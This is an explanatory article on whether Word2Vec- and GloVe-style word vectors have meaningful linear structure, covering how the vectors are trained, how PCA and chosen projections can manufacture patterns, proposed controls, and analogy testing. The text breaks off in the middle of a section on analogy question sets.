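# Do Word2Vec-style word vectors have meaningful linear structure, and how can it be tested?

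## Word vectors and the claim that they have linear structure

A word vector, or static embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word and stays the same in every sentence the word appears in. A program computes the numbers from a large body of text, using only co-occurrence, meaning which words appear near which others and how often. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published Word2Vec in 2013, and a group at Stanford University published GloVe (Global Vectors) in 2014. These two methods made word vectors common. A typical vector has 300 numbers, according to *Word2Vec* (Church, 2016), a column about the method's popularity. Each word is then a point in a 300-dimensional space.

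The researchers who developed both methods reported that these points are arranged in a surprisingly orderly way. Categories and relations, such as gender or capital city, seemed to form clusters, directions and parallel lines, although the program had not been explicitly taught them. Sceptics answer that a person who chooses the words and the viewing angle can get the same picture from random points, and that classifiers trained on the vectors fail once they have to fit enough examples. Part of the trouble is that "linear structure" covers several different claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

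### Cosine similarity, offsets and projections

In this invented example, each word vector has only three numbers: man is (1, 0, 2), woman is (−1, 0, 2), king is (1, 3, 2) and queen is (−1, 3, 2).

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two words' vectors, is the usual measure of how alike the words are. It equals the sum of the products of matching coordinates, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths: cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|). A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. For man and woman, the cosine similarity is (−1 + 0 + 4) / (√5 × √5) = 0.6. It is 0.86 for king and queen and 0.36 for king and woman.

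The offset between two related words is the difference between their vectors. Here man − woman is (2, 0, 0), and so is king − queen. The four points therefore form a parallelogram (here a rectangle), and king − man + woman exactly equals queen.

People can't visualize 300 dimensions, so they plot projections. A projection is a linear map to fewer dimensions, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the weights that keep as much of the points' variance as possible, and it doesn't use labels. In the example, the third coordinate is 2 for every word, so it has no variance. The second has a variance of 2.25 and the first a variance of 1. PCA down to two dimensions keeps the first two coordinates and preserves the rectangle exactly. PCA down to one dimension keeps only the second coordinate, which holds 69% of the variance. Man and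 woman then land on the same point, so the projection loses the gender offset even though it was perfectly regular.

The same thing happens with real vectors. *Visual Exploration of Semantic Relationships in Neural Word Embeddings* (Liu, Bremer and colleagues) points out that PCA shows a relation only if the words on the plot vary more along that relation than in other ways. Countries, for example, can differ more from one another than from their currencies. The University of Bern's *Word Embeddings Visualization*, a web tool that draws PCA maps, carries a related warning that a word's nearest neighbours in the full space might not be its nearest neighbours on the map.

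### How Word2Vec learns its vectors

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two versions of Word2Vec. The continuous bag-of-words version (CBOW) averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle. Skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the middle one. The famous plot of countries and capitals shows skip-gram vectors, so that version is worth examining more closely.

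In skip-gram every word has two vectors: an input vector for when it is the middle word, and an output vector for when it is a neighbour. A window slides along the text. At each position the program adjusts the vectors so that the model assigns a higher probability to the words that actually stand within a few places of the middle word. If v is the input vector of the middle word and u the output vector of a neighbour, that probability is

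exp(u·v) / Σ exp(u′·v),

where the sum runs over the output vector u′ of every word in the vocabulary. The training objective is the average logarithm of this probability over the whole text. The sum is the obstacle: it has between a hundred thousand and ten million terms, and the program would have to compute it afresh for every training example.

Negative sampling gets round this. The method comes from Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, and it swaps the hard question (which word of the whole vocabulary stands here?) for an easy one: did this pair of words come from the text, or from a random draw? For each true pair the program draws k random words, with output vectors u₁ to uₖ, and tries to increase

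log σ(u·v) + log σ(−u₁·v) + … + log σ(−uₖ·v),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 random words useful for small bodies of text and as few as 2 to 5 enough for large ones. The draws follow word frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 16 times as common as another comes up only 8 times as often. They chose that power because it worked best in their trials. The program also skips many occurrences of very frequent words; at the usual setting, a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences.

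Goldberg and Levy (2014) found the paper's brief explanation of the formula "somewhat cryptic and hard to follow", and wrote a separate note, *word2vec Explained*, to derive it. The updates are simple, though. If the middle word is *France* and a true neighbour is *Paris*, the program adds a small multiple of the output vector of *Paris* to the input vector of *France*. The multiple is the learning rate times 1 − σ(u·v). With a learning rate of 0.025, it is 0.0125 when the dot product is 0 and about 0.00045 when the dot product has grown to 4, by which point the pair barely moves. For a random word, such as *teapot*, the program subtracts the output vector of *teapot* times the learning rate times σ(u·v). By the same rule, the output vector of *Paris* moves towards the input vector of *France*, and the output vector of *teapot* moves away from it. All other vectors stay the same.

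Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, compares the process to strings that drag vectors back and forth until they settle, and notes that "closer" here means a larger dot product, not a shorter distance. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) also describes context words pulling on a vector and random words pushing it away. The updates never compare two input vectors directly. *France* and *Italy* end up near each other because many of the same output vectors have pulled on both.

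Researchers call this model shallow because it has no non-linear hidden layer. Earlier neural language models had one, and it accounted for most of their computation, so Mikolov and colleagues removed it. The resulting model looks up a vector in one table and computes its dot products with rows of another. With it, they could learn vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day, and by the autumn of 2013 a single machine could process more than 100 billion words in that time. The simplicity also makes the model easier to analyse. Church notes that later work connected Word2Vec's similarities to pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio of how often two words co-occur to how often they would if they were independent.

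### How GloVe learns its vectors, and what people still use them for

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) starts by counting how often each word occurs within ten words of each other word, with a pair d words apart adding 1/d to the total. Its motivating example is *ice* and *steam*. In a text of 6 billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*. For *gas* the ratio is 0.085. For *water*, which is related to both, it is 1.36, and for *fashion*, which is related to neither, it is 0.96. The ratios are much better than the raw probabilities at identifying words that distinguish *ice* from *steam*.

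Pennington and colleagues therefore looked for vectors whose differences carry these ratios. They arrived at the equation

w·c + b + b′ = log X,

where w is the vector of a word, c the vector of a context word, b and b′ are one adjustable number for each, and X is the count for the pair. Now subtract the equation for *steam* from the one for *ice*. The dot product of the offset *ice* − *steam* with the context vector of *solid* must equal log 8.9, about 2.2, apart from a constant that is the same for all context words. With *gas* it must be about −2.5, and with *fashion* close to 0.

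No set of 300-number vectors satisfies all these equations exactly, so the program minimises a weighted sum of the squared errors. A pair with a count of 100 or more gets full weight. A pair with a lower count X gets a weight of (X/100)^(3/4), which is 0.03 for a count of 1. The program ignores pairs that never co-occur, which make up 75% to 95% of the table. Each word again has two vectors, and the published GloVe vector is their sum.

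Pennington and colleagues chose to use vector differences in this derivation because vector spaces are "inherently linear structures". The equation gives every offset a meaning in terms of co-occurrence, but it does not make king − queen equal to man − woman. That equality depends on whether the two pairs have the same co-occurrence ratios across context words in the texts.

Modern language models compute a new vector for a word in each sentence, and they have replaced static vectors for many tasks. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) still see a use for static vectors where training data are scarce, where computing power is limited, and in interpretability research. The 2014 GloVe vectors had no entry for *covid*, and their makers had not carefully documented the exact training data. In 2024, Carlson and colleagues therefore trained two new sets, one on 11.9 billion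 tokens of Wikipedia and newswire and the other on 220 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and Reddit posts. The Wikipedia and newswire set covers about 1.3 million words, up from 400,000 in 2014.

The gains from ten more years of text came mostly from the larger vocabulary, and the vectors' geometry did not clearly improve. On newswire from 2023, a program that tags the names of people, places and organisations scored 84.6 out of 100 with the new 50-number vectors and 82.1 with the old ones. With 300 numbers per word, the gap shrank to 0.4 points (84.9 against 84.5), and on a news benchmark from 2003 it nearly vanished. Analogy accuracy hardly changed at 300 dimensions, and agreement with human ratings of word similarity fell slightly.

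Static vectors are also still used in teaching. Vieira runs interactive demonstrations on 100-dimensional GloVe vectors in the reader's browser in *steering embeddings*, and describes the result of training as "a space with approximately linear structure". Many readers first meet the idea in such a demonstration or in one of the plots from 2013 and 2014.

### The plots that made the claim famous

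The best documented of the early plots shows countries and their capitals. Mikolov and colleagues used PCA to project 1,000-dimensional skip-gram vectors to two dimensions. Their caption presents the plot as evidence that the model can "automatically organize concepts", since the training included no information about what a capital city means. The caption gives the dimension and projection method, but not the number of words, how they were chosen, or which text the model was trained on. The plot may well come from the 1,000-dimensional model described elsewhere in the paper, which was trained on about 33 billion words using hierarchical softmax, an alternative to negative sampling.

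*Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (Mikolov, Le and Sutskever, 2013) plots English and Spanish vectors for numbers and animals, with five words in each panel. The caption discloses that the vectors were projected by PCA and then "manually rotated" "to accentuate their similarity", but it omits the original dimension. With only five points and a free choice of rotation, it is easy to make two panels look alike. The paper also reports a proper test, in which a linear map from English vectors to Spanish ones was fitted on the 5,000 most frequent words and tried on the next 1,000. With fairly small training texts, the right translation came first for 33% of the test words, against 19% for a method based on raw co-occurrence counts and 13% for one based on spelling. This result is much better evidence of shared geometry than the plot, because the test words were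 not used to fit the map.

The GloVe plots are on the Stanford NLP Group's project page, not in the 2014 paper. The lines joining man to woman, company to chief executive, and city to zip code run nearly parallel. The group writes that one might expect man − woman, king − queen and brother − sister to be "roughly equal", and points to the plots as evidence. The accompanying text doesn't give the number of words, the dimension of the vectors, or the projection method. Liu and colleagues found that researchers commonly apply PCA to carefully chosen subsets of words and often publish the result with little information about how they made it.

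Vector arithmetic did at least as much as the plots to spread the idea. Mikolov and colleagues reported that Madrid − Spain + France is closer to Paris than to any other word, and GloVe answered 75% of a standard set of such analogy questions correctly. Church calls the analogy "man is to woman as king is to x" the hook that drew people in, since anyone could download the software and watch it produce *queen*.

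### Four claims under one name

A plot with parallel lines between two neat groups suggests several things at once, and they need not stand or fall together.

The mildest claim is that similar words lie close together. The nearest neighbours of *frog* in GloVe include *toad*, *lizard* and the frog genera *litoria* and *rana*, according to the Stanford NLP Group. Words lie close together when they appear in similar contexts, which only partly matches similarity in meaning. An exercise in Google's machine-learning course shows that *iii* is closer to *iv* than to *third*, and that the first several neighbours of *orange* are colours, with *juice* in 14th place. Mikolov and colleagues wrote that it is simple to show that *France* is similar to *Italy*, but much harder to show that *small* is to *smaller* as *big* is to *bigger*.

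A stronger claim is that a flat boundary can separate a category from all other words. This means that some weighted sum of the coordinates is above a threshold for words in the category and below it for the rest. In the invented example, the male words are those whose first coordinate is above 0. An even stronger claim is that a graded property, such as size or date, corresponds to a direction, so that a weighted sum of the coordinates rises and falls with the property. A direction for size has to place *dog* between *mouse* and *horse*, which a boundary between large and small animals does not have to do.

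The parallel lines illustrate the claim that a relation has the same offset for every pair. This is easy to confuse with the claim that a flat boundary separates the two groups, but neither implies the other. If we exchange the vectors of *woman* and *queen* in the invented example, the first coordinate still separates male from female perfectly, but man − woman is now (2, −3, 0) and king − queen is (2, 3, 0), so the lines cross. If we instead keep the original vectors and add *uncle* at (5, 1, 2) and *aunt* at (3, 1, 2), all three pairs have the offset (2, 0, 0), but *aunt* lies inside the triangle formed by *man*, *king* and *uncle*, so no flat boundary can separate *aunt* from those three words. Liu and colleagues' plotting method treats the two properties separately, using one axis for the boundary between the groups and the other for lining up the pairs.

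| Claim | What has to be true of the vectors | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar words lie close together | High cosine similarity between words that people judge alike | Lists of nearest neighbours; correlation with human similarity ratings |
| A flat boundary splits off a category | A weighted sum of coordinates passes a threshold for members only | A linear classifier on single words, scored on words it was not fitted to |
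| A graded property runs along a direction | A weighted sum of coordinates tracks the property's value | A linear regression, scored on words it was not fitted to |
| A relation has the same offset for every pair | The differences b − a agree in direction and length | Analogy questions; direct comparison of the offsets |

Document classification is a less direct test. The classifier usually works on the average of a document's word vectors, so its accuracy depends on what information the averaging preserves as well as on the positions of the individual word vectors. A two-dimensional map is the weakest test, because a reader can see support for any of the four claims in it.

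## What a two-dimensional map of words can show

In February 2025 PaulHoule, a user of the forum Hacker News, argued that plots of kings and queens, or of cities and zip codes, are no evidence that word vectors contain any information about royalty or geography. Such plots show about 20 words from a space of perhaps 50 dimensions, and in such a space some projection will put 20 randomly chosen points exactly where you want them. The mathematics is correct, but whether it discredits a particular plot depends on how the plot's maker chose the projection and the words.

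### Why some projection fits any picture

If the vectors of n words are the rows of a table X with d columns, a linear map to the page is a table W with d rows and two columns, and XW gives the position of every word. To produce a particular picture, W must satisfy XW = Y, where Y is a table with n rows and two columns that lists the desired positions. With 20 words and 50 numbers per word, this gives 40 equations in 100 unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions for any Y as long as no word's vector is a weighted sum of the others. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights is W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y.

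Four words are enough to do this by hand. Let king be (1, 0, 0, 0), queen (0, 1, 0, 0), man (0, 0, 1, 0) and woman (0, 0, 0, 1). These "one-hot" vectors hold no information about meaning: every word is equally far from every other, and the offsets king − queen and man − woman are at right angles. X is now the identity matrix, so XW = W, and the rows of W are simply the words' positions on the page. Set them to

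king (1, 3), queen (−1, 3), man (1, 0), woman (−1, 0),

and the map shows a perfect rectangle, in which both gender offsets equal (2, 0).

Adding a fifth word, prince, shows that the map was fitted only to the first four. Prince gets its own coordinate, so its vector is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the other four vectors get a 0 in fifth place. The positions of the first four words don't constrain the fifth row of W, so the smallest-weight solution leaves it at (0, 0). This puts prince at the origin, halfway between man and woman and well below the other royals. Someone who knows that a prince is male and royal could set the fifth row to (1, 3), but that would only fit the map to five words, and a sixth would still land at the origin.

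With random vectors that lack all those zeros, new words scatter instead of piling up on one spot. If the smallest-weight solution fits 20 random 50-number vectors to a chosen picture, new random words land around the origin with about √(20/29), or 83%, of the picture's spread. The map looks well filled even though a new word's position has nothing to do with its meaning.

The general theorem comes from Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*. It applies to any n points in general position (roughly, without redundancies such as exact duplicates) that have at least n − 1 coordinates. For any arrangement of n points in the plane that do not all lie on one line, some orthogonal projection of the data matches the arrangement up to an affine map. An orthogonal projection is stricter than an arbitrary W, since its two axes must be at right angles and have the same scale. An affine map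 may shift, stretch or slant the picture, but parallel lines stay parallel, and two groups separated by a line stay separated. People look for these features in word maps, so requiring an orthogonal projection does little to limit which patterns a map can be made to show. In the one-hot example, the two columns of W are already at right angles, and scaling each to length 1 still gives a rectangle, 1 wide and 0.71 tall.

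Pires and Branco found a projection of 400 face photographs, each with 10,304 pixels, in which the photographs formed a pattern drawn beforehand. They did the same with 62 tissue samples, each with measurements of 2,000 genes, using a pattern that separated the 22 normal samples from the 40 tumours.

By the theorem, vectors of 50 numbers can produce any picture of up to 51 words, and vectors of 300 numbers any picture of up to 301. With more words than that, the freedom to choose the picture shrinks gradually. When Pires and Branco kept only 60 randomly chosen genes, then 50, and so on down to 10, they could no longer match the pattern exactly, but the two groups were still noticeably apart at 10. Some of that separation may be genuine, since tumours do differ from normal tissue. If the vectors are pure noise, the best-fitting linear map reproduces, on average, a share d/(n − 1) of the variance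 in the chosen picture, where n is the number of words and d is the length of each vector.

| Words on the map | Share of an arbitrary picture matched by random 50-number vectors | Same, for random 300-number vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 50% | 100% |
| 301 | 17% | 100% |
| 1,001 | 5% | 30% |
| 10,001 | 0.5% | 3% |

If the map explains 50% of the variance in the chosen positions, the correlation between the chosen and fitted positions is about 0.7, which is high enough to make a plot look convincing. A good fit to a chosen picture is weak evidence of linear structure unless the map is fitted to many times more words than the vectors have dimensions.

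### Random projections, and PCA of random points

In the argument so far, the points are random and a person chooses the projection. This differs from a random projection, which projects real word vectors onto directions chosen at random, independently of the data.

Random projections have a good reputation because of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. It says that if points are projected onto a randomly chosen subspace with enough dimensions, and the result is scaled up to offset the average shrinkage, every distance comes out nearly right. In one common version, about 8 ln(n)/ε² dimensions are enough to keep all squared distances among n points within a factor of 1 ± ε. For 20 words, even with a generous tolerance of 50%, that is 8 × 3.0 / 0.25, or 96 dimensions. On a random two-dimensional map, squared distances are right on average, but about one pair in ten appears at less than a tenth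 of its true squared distance, and about one in seven at more than twice its true squared distance.

So a random map is a poor guide to which words are neighbours, but it is better at showing offsets. Every linear map sends equal offsets to equal offsets, so if man − woman equals king − queen in 300 dimensions, the two lines are parallel on any linear map. Offsets that are not parallel in the full space rarely look parallel on a random map. If two offsets are at right angles in the full space, the angle between them on the map is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 180 degrees, so they come within 13 degrees of each other only 7% of the time. For five unrelated pairs, the chance that the other four lines all fall within 13 degrees of the first is about 1 in 37,000. Parallel lines on a random map of words chosen in advance are therefore evidence of a pattern in the vectors, though the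 pattern may only be that the two groups of words lie far apart.

PCA is in between. It looks at the data, unlike a random projection, but not at any wanted picture, so nobody can steer it towards a parallelogram. What it does with noise is exaggerate. Take 20 random points in 50 dimensions. Once PCA has subtracted their mean, they span 19 directions. If these shared the variance equally, each would hold 1/19, or 5.3%, and two would hold 10.5%. But PCA picks the directions in which chance has spread the points most. Random-matrix theory puts the upper edge of that chance variation at

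(√50 + √19)² / (50 × 19) = 13.8%

for a single component. In a sample this small the two largest components usually fall a little short of the edge, at about 12.5% and 11%, so together they hold roughly 23% of the variance. A caption that reports "the first two components explain a quarter of the variance" for 20 words and 50 dimensions has reported what noise gives. With 300-number vectors the corresponding figure for 20 random points is about 15%.

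The famous plot of countries and capitals was made with PCA, not by solving XW = Y, so the objection in its pure form doesn't apply to it. But the choice of words can have much the same effect. Suppose someone has 50 word pairs whose lines on a PCA map point in random directions. A 26-degree range of directions contains 3.6 of those lines on average, and the fullest such range contains more. If they publish only the pairs in the fullest range, the plot shows several nearly parallel lines. Readers can't detect this selection from the plot, so failing to explain in the caption how the words were chosen is a serious omission.

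### Parallel lines between two clusters

PCA can mislead even when the words are chosen honestly. Schluter (2018) raises this problem in *The word analogy testing caveat*, as part of a wider criticism of analogy tests. PCA on the whole vocabulary shows parallel offsets only by luck, because it can lose them, as it lost the gender offset in the three-number example of man, woman, king and queen. Running PCA on only the two groups of words being compared produces parallel lines almost automatically, provided that each group forms a cluster.

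The second half is worth working through with numbers. Suppose the countries form one cluster on the map and the capitals another. Their centres are 6 units apart, and each cluster has a spread (standard deviation) of 1 in both directions. The gap between the clusters is the largest source of variance, so PCA makes it the horizontal axis. Every line from a country to a capital has to cross that gap. The heights of its two ends each vary with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference in height has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.4, over a run of 6. The typical tilt is

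arctan(1.4 / 6) ≈ 13 degrees,

and half of all pairs of lines differ from each other by less than about 13 degrees. To most eyes that is a set of roughly parallel lines. Nothing in the calculation depends on which capital belongs to which country. Join France to Tokyo and Japan to Rome, and the lines tilt by the same 13 degrees.

The map also hides most of the difference in direction between such offsets, because it keeps only two of the full space's 50 dimensions. If the clusters have a spread of 1 in every dimension, two shuffled offsets share the gap of 6, but the words' individual variation adds about 100 to each offset's squared length. Their cosine similarity is then about 36 / (36 + 100) = 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees.

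Schluter makes the underlying point by swapping the vectors of *Dane* and *Frenchman*, as the three-number example did with *woman* and *queen*. The average cosine similarity among the nationality words is unchanged, but their offsets from the language names no longer match.

Schluter concludes that, unless there is no clustering at all, "PCA will give the evidence of word analogies one desires". That is right about a plot shown by itself, but too strong if the plot is shown with a control, because the pairing affects the heights of the points. If each capital stands within about 0.3 units of its country's height, the lines joining the true pairs tilt by about 3 degrees, while those joining shuffled pairs tilt by 13. The evidence in a plot of this kind is that the countries and their capitals come in the same order from top to bottom, and the slope of the lines counts for very little, although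 readers notice it first.

### Searching noise for structure

People often look at more than one map before they publish. Projection pursuit, which statisticians have studied since the 1970s, is a systematic version of this. It searches the projections of a data set for one that looks interesting, usually one in which the points don't follow a bell curve. A search is needed because most projections are uninteresting, and Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1984 that this is so even for data with plenty of structure. As *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) summarises their theorem, when many high-dimensional vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another, most one-dimensional projections are close to a bell curve "regardless of the structure of the data". So a shapeless random map of word vectors is weak evidence that they lack structure.

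However, this search can find apparent structure in pure noise. In *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) studied projections of Gaussian noise as the number of points and the number of dimensions both grow. If the dimensions far outnumber the points, then for any distribution, some projection approximates it. If the two grow in proportion, projections can still approximate some non-bell-shaped distributions but not others. All projections look like noise only when the points far outnumber the dimensions. Projections that use only a few of the original coordinates stay bell-shaped even when the two numbers grow in proportion. Restricting the search to these projections suits genes better than word vectors, because skip-gram's training objective gives no special meaning to a single coordinate. Rotating all of its vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged.

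This theorem is about data with no clusters, so when we are free to choose the projection, we can get a clustered picture even if there are no types of cell to find. *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019) misreads the theorem as encouragement, saying that if types of cell differ in gene expression, then some projection lets us see the clusters.

Later work has measured how much apparent structure a search can find in noise. Zhou and Montanari (2022), in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*, studied limits on the possible projections when the numbers of points and dimensions grow in proportion. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, determined exactly which of the existing one-dimensional distributions a broad class of efficient algorithms can find. The simplest version of their result ignores whether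 a point falls to the left or the right of the centre. It implies that the projected distribution can depart from a bell curve by at most 1/√α standard deviations (as a root mean square), where α is the number of points per dimension. With 600 words in 300 dimensions, α is 2 and the limit is 0.71, so a search could still find a good deal of structure in pure noise. With 60,000 words, the limit is 0.07. A projection that exceeds the limit suggests that the data are not plain Gaussian noise, but in word vectors, differences in word frequency alone could produce such a projection.

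A search for a revealing direction can also find a perfect split in pure noise. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, looked for the direction with the lowest excess kurtosis, a measure that is 0 for a bell curve and reaches its minimum of −2 when half the points sit at one value and half at another. They added dimensions of pure noise to data with two real groups. Once there were at least n − 1 noise dimensions for an even number n of points, some direction made entirely of noise reached −2, with probability 1. A plot along that direction would show two perfectly separated groups, even though the excess kurtosis along it is 0 in the population the points came from.

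Twenty words can be divided into two groups of ten in 92,378 ways, and if their vectors are 50-dimensional noise, every division has a direction that separates the two groups perfectly. Classifiers look good on small sets of words for the same reason. Grozavescu and Girolami found that testing such a direction on fresh data reveals that the separation doesn't hold, but doesn't help find the right direction. They found that it did help to restrict the search beforehand to a subspace known to contain the signal.

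### Simplices and right angles from random words

A recent dispute about language models involves geometry more elaborate than a few parallel lines. A large language model computes new vectors for each text, but it also has one fixed vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), which it uses to score how likely that token is to come next. These "unembedding" vectors play the same role as the output vectors in skip-gram. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied them in Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They reported that categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile form the corners of a simplex, the family of shapes that includes the triangle and the tetrahedron. They also reported that hierarchy appears as right angles, with the vector for *animal* perpendicular to the vector from *animal*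 to *mammal*.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on five meaningless categories, each made up of about a hundred random words. One began with *toaster*, *penguin*, *jelly*, *cactus* and *submarine*. These categories also formed simplices and showed the same right angles. The animal categories showed both patterns too when the researchers replaced the model's trained vectors with random ones.

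Part of the explanation is a step called whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors have the same variance in every direction. Pires and Branco had proved that if n points have at least n − 1 coordinates, whitening based on those points turns them into the corners of a regular simplex, whatever the data were. With any 20 words, for example, every pair ends up exactly √38, or about 6.2, apart. Gemma-2B has more tokens than dimensions (2,048), so the result doesn't apply exactly. But the cosine similarity of two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions is typically only about 1/√2048 ≈ 0.02 away from 0, so one should expect near-right angles by default.

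The right angles between a category and its parent have a further cause, which a toy example from Golechha and colleagues makes clear. Take the letters a to f, give them one-hot vectors, and declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is a special kind of blegg called a "lant". Represent each category by the average of its members:

blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The step from blegg to lant is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with blegg is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The two vectors are exactly perpendicular, even though the categories are meaningless, because the lant is one of the bleggs in the average.

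The original team accepted that its first experiments had too few controls, and added several. Giving each concept a random parent destroyed the right angles, so high dimension alone does not produce them. Shuffling the vectors among the tokens did not destroy them, as the blegg example would predict, because the child's words were still among the parent's. When the team then estimated child and parent from separately drawn samples of words, only the real vectors kept their right angles. The right angle in the blegg example also disappears if we estimate blegg from b and c alone, since the step from blegg to lant then has a cosine of −0.58 with blegg. In slides for the published version, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) also compared the cosine similarities of the real concept vectors with those of shuffled ones.

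The critics also objected that *joy* looked perpendicular to *sadness*, when opposites should point in opposite directions. The team replied that they had not estimated a vector for *joy* when making the plot. When they did estimate one, its cosine similarity with *sadness* was 0.22, whereas perpendicular vectors would have a similarity of 0 and opposite vectors −1.

The right angles therefore passed a control that could have refuted them. The evidence for the simplices is weaker, because random words produce the same shape, and the shape is what the three-dimensional plots show most clearly. The team's defence was that their theory predicts that individual words should fall at the corners, and that words do fall near them.

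Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, returned to Word2Vec-style vectors, building them with 2,048 numbers per word. They took small trees of 15 words each from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns into categories and subcategories. They used PCA rather than a projection chosen to show a tree, which could have produced any tree with so many dimensions and so few words. They stated in advance that the first component should give all the words the same sign, the second should split the tree into its two main branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones should make finer splits, such as birds from fish.

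Nava and Wyart had to choose which direction to show in their figure, because the theory predicts that the third and fourth components are tied, so any rotation within that plane is equally valid. Their main test avoids this choice by comparing the whole space spanned by the top k components with the predicted one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and k/15 is chance. They ran it on up to 5,000 trees for each starting word, and again after shuffling which vector belonged to which word. The real vectors matched substantially better than the shuffled ones for trees under *organism* and *cognition*, and consistently better across the other starting words. The result covers only words with a single meaning among the candidates, a vocabulary more favorable to the theory than ordinary English.

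### Making a map that could fail

A map is stronger evidence if it had a fair chance of not showing the expected pattern. Before plotting anything, the mapmaker should choose the words by a rule, such as taking every country that occurs more than a certain number of times in the training text, together with its capital. If the rule brings in awkward cases, like *Georgia* or *Mexico City*, the mapmaker can explain in the caption how they were handled.

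The next test is to fit the projection on one set of words and use it to plot another. This means splitting the pairs at random into two halves, running PCA on the first half, and saving the mean vector m and the table of weights W. Each word x from the second half is then plotted at (x − m)W, without refitting, rotating or swapping components. If the order in the first map came from luck or fitting, the second half will look disordered, as *prince* did in the one-hot example. The caption should give the number of words, the number of dimensions, any rescaling of the vectors, and the share of the held-out words' variance that the map keeps.

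Neither that share nor the picture means much without a comparison to noise. Pires and Branco recommend generating artificial data sets that resemble the real one and analysing them the same way. In their example, they ran five outlier-detection methods on the 40 tumour samples, each set to flag about one sample in 40 if the data were well behaved. The methods flagged 10, 6, 21, 8 and 5 samples. On 500 simulated data sets with the same means and covariances, the median counts were 12, 4, 17, 2 and 2. So the first method flagged slightly fewer samples in the real data than it typically did in the simulated data.

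Two controls can detect most of the problems with a word map. The random-vector control gives every word a random vector of the same length and repeats the whole procedure, including any selection of words or components. This shows how much order the method creates by itself. The shuffled control keeps the points in place but redraws the lines with capitals matched to the wrong countries, which removes the pairing and leaves the clusters. If a map passes the first control but fails the second, it is evidence for two clusters, and the parallel lines add no further evidence.

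If a claim is about which words are close together, the map needs to be checked against the original vector space. Google's teaching widget reduces 10,000 Word2Vec vectors to three dimensions and highlights the words nearest to a chosen word in the original space, so students can see when the picture shows them far from it.

The controls should appear beside the real map, at the same size and scale. In a stricter test, someone who hasn't seen the real map is shown it mixed in with 19 shuffled ones, all without labels, and picks the one with the most nearly parallel lines. A random guess would be right one time in 20. A computer can make a similar comparison by measuring the average angle between the lines for the true pairs and for each of 999 shuffles, then counting the shuffles whose lines are at least as close to parallel.

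## Testing analogies and parallel offsets

Analogy questions test for parallel offsets using the full vectors, so nobody has to choose a projection. Interest in them grew quickly after *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reported that each relation between words has its own characteristic offset. If so, the offset from *man* to *woman* should be about the same as the offset from *king* to *queen*, and a program can check thousands of such analogies. However, the standard scoring rules can produce a high score even when the offsets contribute little.

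### One question by hand

The test consists of questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" The program treats each one the same way:

1. Look up the vectors of a, b and c, usually after scaling every vector to length 1.
2. Compute b − a + c, which is c moved by the offset from a to b.
3. Find the cosine similarity between this point and every word in the vocabulary.
4. Cross out a, b and c, and return the most similar word that remains.
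5. Count the question as correct if that word is the expected answer, d.

Take "man is to woman as king is to what?" with these invented vectors: man (2, 1, 4), woman (1, 1, 4), king (2, 5, 1), queen (−1, 5, 1) and throne (1, 3, 4). The example skips the scaling, which wouldn't change the answers here. Woman − man + king is (1, 5, 1), and the similarities are:

| Word | Cosine similarity with (1, 5, 1) |
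|---|---|
| king | 0.98 |
| queen | 0.93 |
| throne | 0.75 |
| man | 0.46 |
| woman | 0.45 |

The closest word is *king*, but step 4 excludes it, so the program returns *queen* and scores a point. It would have returned *queen* even without *man* and *woman*, because *queen* is the nearest neighbour of *king* (0.84, against 0.75 for *throne*). Reversing the offset would also have returned *queen*, because king − woman + man is (3, 5, 1), which is slightly closer to *queen* (0.75) than to *throne* (0.73).

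In this example, the offsets from *man* to *woman* and from *king* to *queen* are exactly parallel, but the second is three times as long. Without step 4, the program would return *king*, and the question would count as a failure even though the offsets are parallel.

### The question sets

The Google set, released with Word2Vec in 2013, has 19,544 questions about 14 relations. Five of the relations concern facts or meanings, such as capitals, currencies and gender, and nine are grammatical, such as plurals and comparatives. Each question combines two word pairs from the same relation, so 23 gender pairs yield 23 × 22 = 506 questions. The relations vary widely in size. The larger of the two relations about capitals has 4,524 questions, and together the two make up 57% of the non-grammatical questions. The MSR set, from Microsoft Research, has 8,000 questions, all grammatical.

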